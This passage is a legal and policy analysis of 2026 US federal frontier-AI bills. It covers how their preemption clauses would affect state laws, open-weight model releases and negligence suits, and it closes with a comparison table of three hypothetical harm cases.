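Section 121 defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for deployment. Deployment means making the model available for use, copying or combination with other software. The savings clause expressly preserves state rules on distribution. Publishing weights falls on the boundary because the decision to publish is part of development, while the publication is distribution.

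If California revived the main rule of SB 1047 and banned the release of weights that pose an unreasonable risk, the state would argue that its rule covers only distribution. The developer would answer that complying requires testing the model and judging the risk before release, which is development. The developer would probably win under *National Meat*.

The answer could change if the company had already offered the model through its own servers. The model would then count as deployed, so publishing the weights six months later would come after deployment. A state could apparently regulate that release, though it could not regulate a company that published the weights on the first day. The sponsors can hardly have intended this, since running a model on company servers first is usually more careful, and the draft would expose a company that did so to more state regulation.

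The draft's federal reporting rules cover the second step only if releasing the weights requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the draft doesn't specify when it does. A large developer would explain in its framework how it decides this, and the Commerce Department could set criteria by regulation. Until it did, a developer might conclude that its tests of the hosted model were enough, even if those tests relied on filters and account bans that stop working once people can download the weights.

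Section 121 also treats anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the modified version. A state ban on stripping safeguards from downloaded models would therefore regulate development, and the federal law would probably override it. Prosecutors could still charge someone who used a stripped model to break into a bank's computers, because hacking laws apply generally.

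### Three years, with a gap at the start

If the draft became law on 1 March 2027, states would have to stop enforcing the laws it covers immediately, because section 121 has no delayed start. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire a licensed auditor. The federal duties, the auditing system and the override of state laws would expire on 1 March 2030, so the complete federal system would operate for about two of the three years.

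A developer that published dangerous weights in June 2027 would have to provide a federal transparency report, since that duty has no delay, but federal and state governments might both be unable to hold it to a safety framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this kind of gap, noting that the federal system depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet, while Congress can override state law at once. Congress could avoid the gap by starting the override on the day the federal duties begin.

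State laws that Congress overrides normally stay on the books, so California could presumably enforce SB 53 again in 2030, after the three-year federal shield expires. The state probably couldn't punish a developer for a release during those three years, even if someone used the weights in an attack in 2031. The victims could still sue for negligence, because the savings clause would have protected their claims throughout.

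The Cato Institute objects that the federal system would be so short-lived that its future would depend on politics. Bullock worries instead that Congress passes AI laws so rarely that a 2026 framework could become permanent, and states would lose the chance to respond to more capable models. Both could be right, since Congress might renew the override of state laws and let the duties lapse, or the reverse. Having the override and the duties expire on the same date, with no separate renewal, would reduce that risk.

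States could get stricter standards and larger penalties in return. Bullock argues that the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for developers' frameworks, whereas xAI satisfies California's SB 53 with a cursory one. State attorneys general could also sue for the federal draft's daily penalties, which could quickly exceed SB 53's maximum fine.

Bullock still considers the draft harmful on balance because the override is so broad. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replacing state rules on the same subjects. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters, and Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO among the override's critics.

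### The FRONTIER Act, before and after revision

Obernolte and Trahan then split up the 269-page draft, which might have gone to eight House committees as a single bill. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would override state duties on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside auditing, and incident reporting. This is close to the exchange Bullock wanted.

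The narrower override makes a large difference to open-weight developers. A revived SB 1047 rule against publishing dangerous weights would probably survive, because it is not a transparency, audit or reporting rule. AB 2013 and state rules on hosts and other deployers would also survive.

The word "new" is ambiguous in the summary, which describes the bill as barring "new substantive obligations" and names the three existing frontier-model laws as its targets. The bill would override those laws if "new" means additional to the federal duties, but not if it means adopted after the federal law. A court would give more weight to the statute's words than to its sponsor's summary, so Congress would do better to name in the statute the laws it wants to override.

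The July summary preserves generally applicable laws but, unlike section 121, doesn't list common-law remedies separately, so the June wording is safer for victims. Negligence suits would probably still survive as general law, but a developer could argue that a verdict holding it liable for not hiring an outside tester imposes a new auditing obligation. Plaintiffs who complained about the decision to publish, as the twenty families would, could largely avoid that argument.

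The July bill also measures size differently from the state laws. A "large" developer needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue that spends $2 billion on AI development and gives its frontier models away would be large under the bill but not under the state laws. This test suits open-weight developers better than a pure revenue test, since giving a model away reduces a company's revenue but not the model's risk.

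By December Trahan had revised the bill, and Obernolte had not signed on. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would give developers almost no relief, because a company that meets the stricter federal rule usually meets the weaker state rule too.

Courts might also struggle to decide which law is stricter. Suppose the federal rule allowed 15 days to report an incident but required more detail, while New York allowed 72 hours. If a court compared each duty separately, a developer might have to meet New York's deadline and then send the federal government a fuller report. If the court compared whole laws, it would have to weigh California's whistleblower protections against a federal audit requirement.

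In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter of the July bill, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork. The existing patchwork for frontier models is fairly mild because the three state laws are so similar. His argument works better as a prediction of what other states may do, but the revised bill would not stop them from doing it.

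### The MONITOR Act and the Senate talks

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime and report that it would leave stronger state laws in force.

Federal approval could give an open-weight developer an unexpected defence in court. If the government approved one exact set of weights and prohibited changes, the developer could argue, like the catheter maker in *Riegel*, that a jury could not require something different. The argument would be weaker if approval meant only that the model met a minimum standard. Congress could settle the matter by expressly stating whether approval bars damages suits.

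Reuters reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach in September 2026. Their bill would have imposed a duty of care on developers of the most capable models and let the government block releases, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. It would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

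The twenty families' case is about that risk, so the wording of the override would decide whether they could sue. If it ended their state claim and only the government could enforce the federal duty of care, a developer could break that duty, pay a fine and owe the families nothing. The senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

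Congress can also displace state law without an override clause, but this is harder. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that a bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would let federal agencies take over the whole field of AI regulation by developing voluntary best practices. That seems doubtful, because a company can follow both voluntary best practices and state law.

### Anthropic's draft and court orders

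In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would require outside evaluations of the largest developers and override state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to stop a dangerous model.

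*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This differs from a shield against damages. The twenty families could apparently still sue for compensation after the killings, but a state attorney general who learned of the developer's test results a week before release could not ask a state court to block publication. This limit would matter most for open-weight releases, because no court can recall downloaded weights, and especially if the Commerce Department were slow or reluctant to act.

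The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an order before having to defend it. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. An order could delay publication of a model while its developer improved the safeguards. No other federal official would have this power, but the summary doesn't extend that limit to state courts.

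An export-control order stopped Anthropic from offering Fable 5 for a time in June, so the company could defend its approach as protection against arbitrary government action. Hashim accepts that the order probably shaped the draft, but objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

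### Ball's draft and the question of control

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model federal statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball (2025), would keep tort law and give courts some guidance on applying it. Under the draft, a court hearing a common-law claim should consider how the developer distributed the model (open-weights release is one listed method) and whether anyone had "material control" in the circumstances that led to the harm.

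A person has material control only if they have both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the AI system in the specific context of the harm. The developer of a downloaded model will rarely meet that test because, even if its licence forbids a certain use, it has no practical way to stop someone with a copy from using the model that way.

The definition of material control leaves out the developer's control before release, when it chose the tests and decided to publish. A jury that focused on material control could overlook the strongest evidence against the developer in the twenty families' case. The other factor, the method of distribution, might correct this, because open-weights release is irreversible and a plaintiff could argue that it called for more care. Ball's draft doesn't specify whether this factor should count for or against the developer.

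Section 4 of the draft states that it creates no new claim, defence or presumption and leaves the burden of proof unchanged, so the twenty families could still sue and win. The section might help a developer that tested carefully, by reminding the court that the developer could not supervise users. But courts can already consider how much control a developer had under negligence law, so the section may change few results.

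Ball's proposal would also bar states for three years from imposing new duties on developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The ban covers rules on the development, training, evaluation or release of models. Disclosure includes safety assessments, so the ban could cover parts of the frontier-model laws, depending again on the meaning of "new". It would probably not cover a state rule against releasing dangerous weights, which is outside the four areas.

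Since mental health is one of the four, a state could not impose a new training rule to stop models from encouraging self-harm, but the parents of a teenager harmed by an open-weight model could still sue for negligence. Ball's draft relies heavily on such suits, on the theory that tort law adapts to new technology better than fixed regulations do. That is plausible for physical injuries caused by an unmodified model, but less persuasive when the injured person cannot prove which model was involved.

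### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats are about to take control of Congress while President Trump remains in office. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is bipartisan interest in several areas, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December.

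Democrats now have less reason to override state laws. They gained six governorships in November and full control of six more state governments, so they can expect some states to go further than Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, will join the House. Cantwell, who wants federal standards and independent audits before the release of covered models, could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

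Republicans can still demand an override in exchange for their votes. Obernolte had sought one for months before he reached the compromise with Trahan, and he accepted federal duties to get it. A future agreement might therefore resemble the July FRONTIER Act more than the December revision. A general ban on damages suits looks much less likely, because many members of both parties have proposed making AI developers easier to sue.

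Some bills could restrict open weights without overriding any state law. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers can't shut down a model running on someone else's computer. The bill could therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of advanced models, unless Congress limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, as SB 1047 did with its shutdown rule.

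### Three cases

Three imagined cases show how much depends on the model and the people involved.

In the first example, an American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. A stranger removes the safeguards and directs the model to attack several power companies. The attack destroys $1.1 billion of equipment and costs the power companies' customers $100 million in lost business, for a total loss of $1.2 billion.

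In the second example, a start-up publishes a small medical model. A clinic runs it unmodified on its own computer, the model confuses two drugs, and a doctor who relies on the answer injures a patient.

In the third, an American cloud company hosts an unmodified Chinese open-weight model. A criminal rents access and uses the model to shut down a hospital's systems, and two patients die. The host's logs contain four days of suspicious requests that nobody looked at.

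| Law or proposal | Attack on power companies | Clinic's patient | Hosted Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Developer has state duties. Suit over the equipment possible, outcome uncertain | No frontier duties. Patient can sue the start-up and the doctor | No frontier duties for the host. Families can sue it, outcome uncertain |
| June draft, section 121 | Federal duties replace most or all state ones for three years. Suit unchanged | Suit unchanged. State rules on developing such models probably fall | Suit unchanged. States can still regulate hosting |
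| July FRONTIER Act | Federal duties added. Override of existing state duties uncertain. Suit probably unchanged | Probably no change | Probably no change for the host |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Federal duties added and stricter state ones stay. Suit probably unchanged | Probably no change | Probably no change for the host |
| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval before release. Effect of approval on the suit uncertain | Probably no change | Uncertain whether anyone needs approval to host the model |
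| Senate talks, September 2026 | Some state duties end. Effect on the suit uncertain | Probably no change | Probably no change for the host |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal duties replace most state ones. Damages suit apparently unchanged | Probably no change | Probably no change for the host |
| Ball's draft | Suit continues. Lack of control helps the developer | Suit continues. Control points to the clinic | Suit continues. Control points to the host |
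| White House clause | No state penalties for the attacker's crime. Effect on damages uncertain | Probably no protection | Host probably unprotected |
| RISE Act | No change | Start-up immune if it meets the disclosure conditions and wasn't reckless | No change |

In the attack on the power companies, the owners of the destroyed equipment have a much better claim than the customers, whose losses are purely financial. No proposal in the table clearly removes the owners' claim, though the White House clause or a law resulting from the Senate talks might.

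Because the stranger directed the attack, it might fall outside the states' definition of catastrophic risk. The developer might then not have to report it to any of the three, despite the size of the loss. The July FRONTIER Act would probably cover the attack, since its definition includes a model's help with a cyber weapon if that help was not otherwise publicly available. The June draft would go further and count any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a reportable incident. Read literally, that would include every successful removal of safeguards that the developer heard about, and reports of trivial cases could make the serious ones harder to notice.

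The second case is the strongest lawsuit of the three because the patient was physically injured and the model was unmodified. The federal proposals on frontier models matter least in this case. Only the RISE Act would clearly change the outcome, by moving the loss from the start-up to the doctor, or to the patient if the doctor was careful. Under section 121, a state could not require developers of medical models to test them for drug errors before release, but it could still regulate how clinics use the models.

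The start-up could cite Ball's material-control factor, because the clinic ran the model and could have switched it off. But the clinic had no practical way to find and correct an error the start-up had trained into the model, so a court might give the factor little weight.

In the third case, the families would probably sue the host, because it is in the United States and they could use its logs to show what it missed. Section 121 expressly preserves state rules on offering AI products and services, so a state could require hosts to watch for signs of an attack. The White House clause would protect the host only if a court counted it as an AI developer.

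The host's position might change if it had retrained the Chinese model before offering it. Under section 121, it would become the developer of the new version, and states could no longer specifically regulate how it retrained the model. States could still regulate the hosting, and the families could still sue. Under the White House clause, the retraining might qualify the host for protection from state penalties for the criminal's acts, even if the retraining had made the model no safer.
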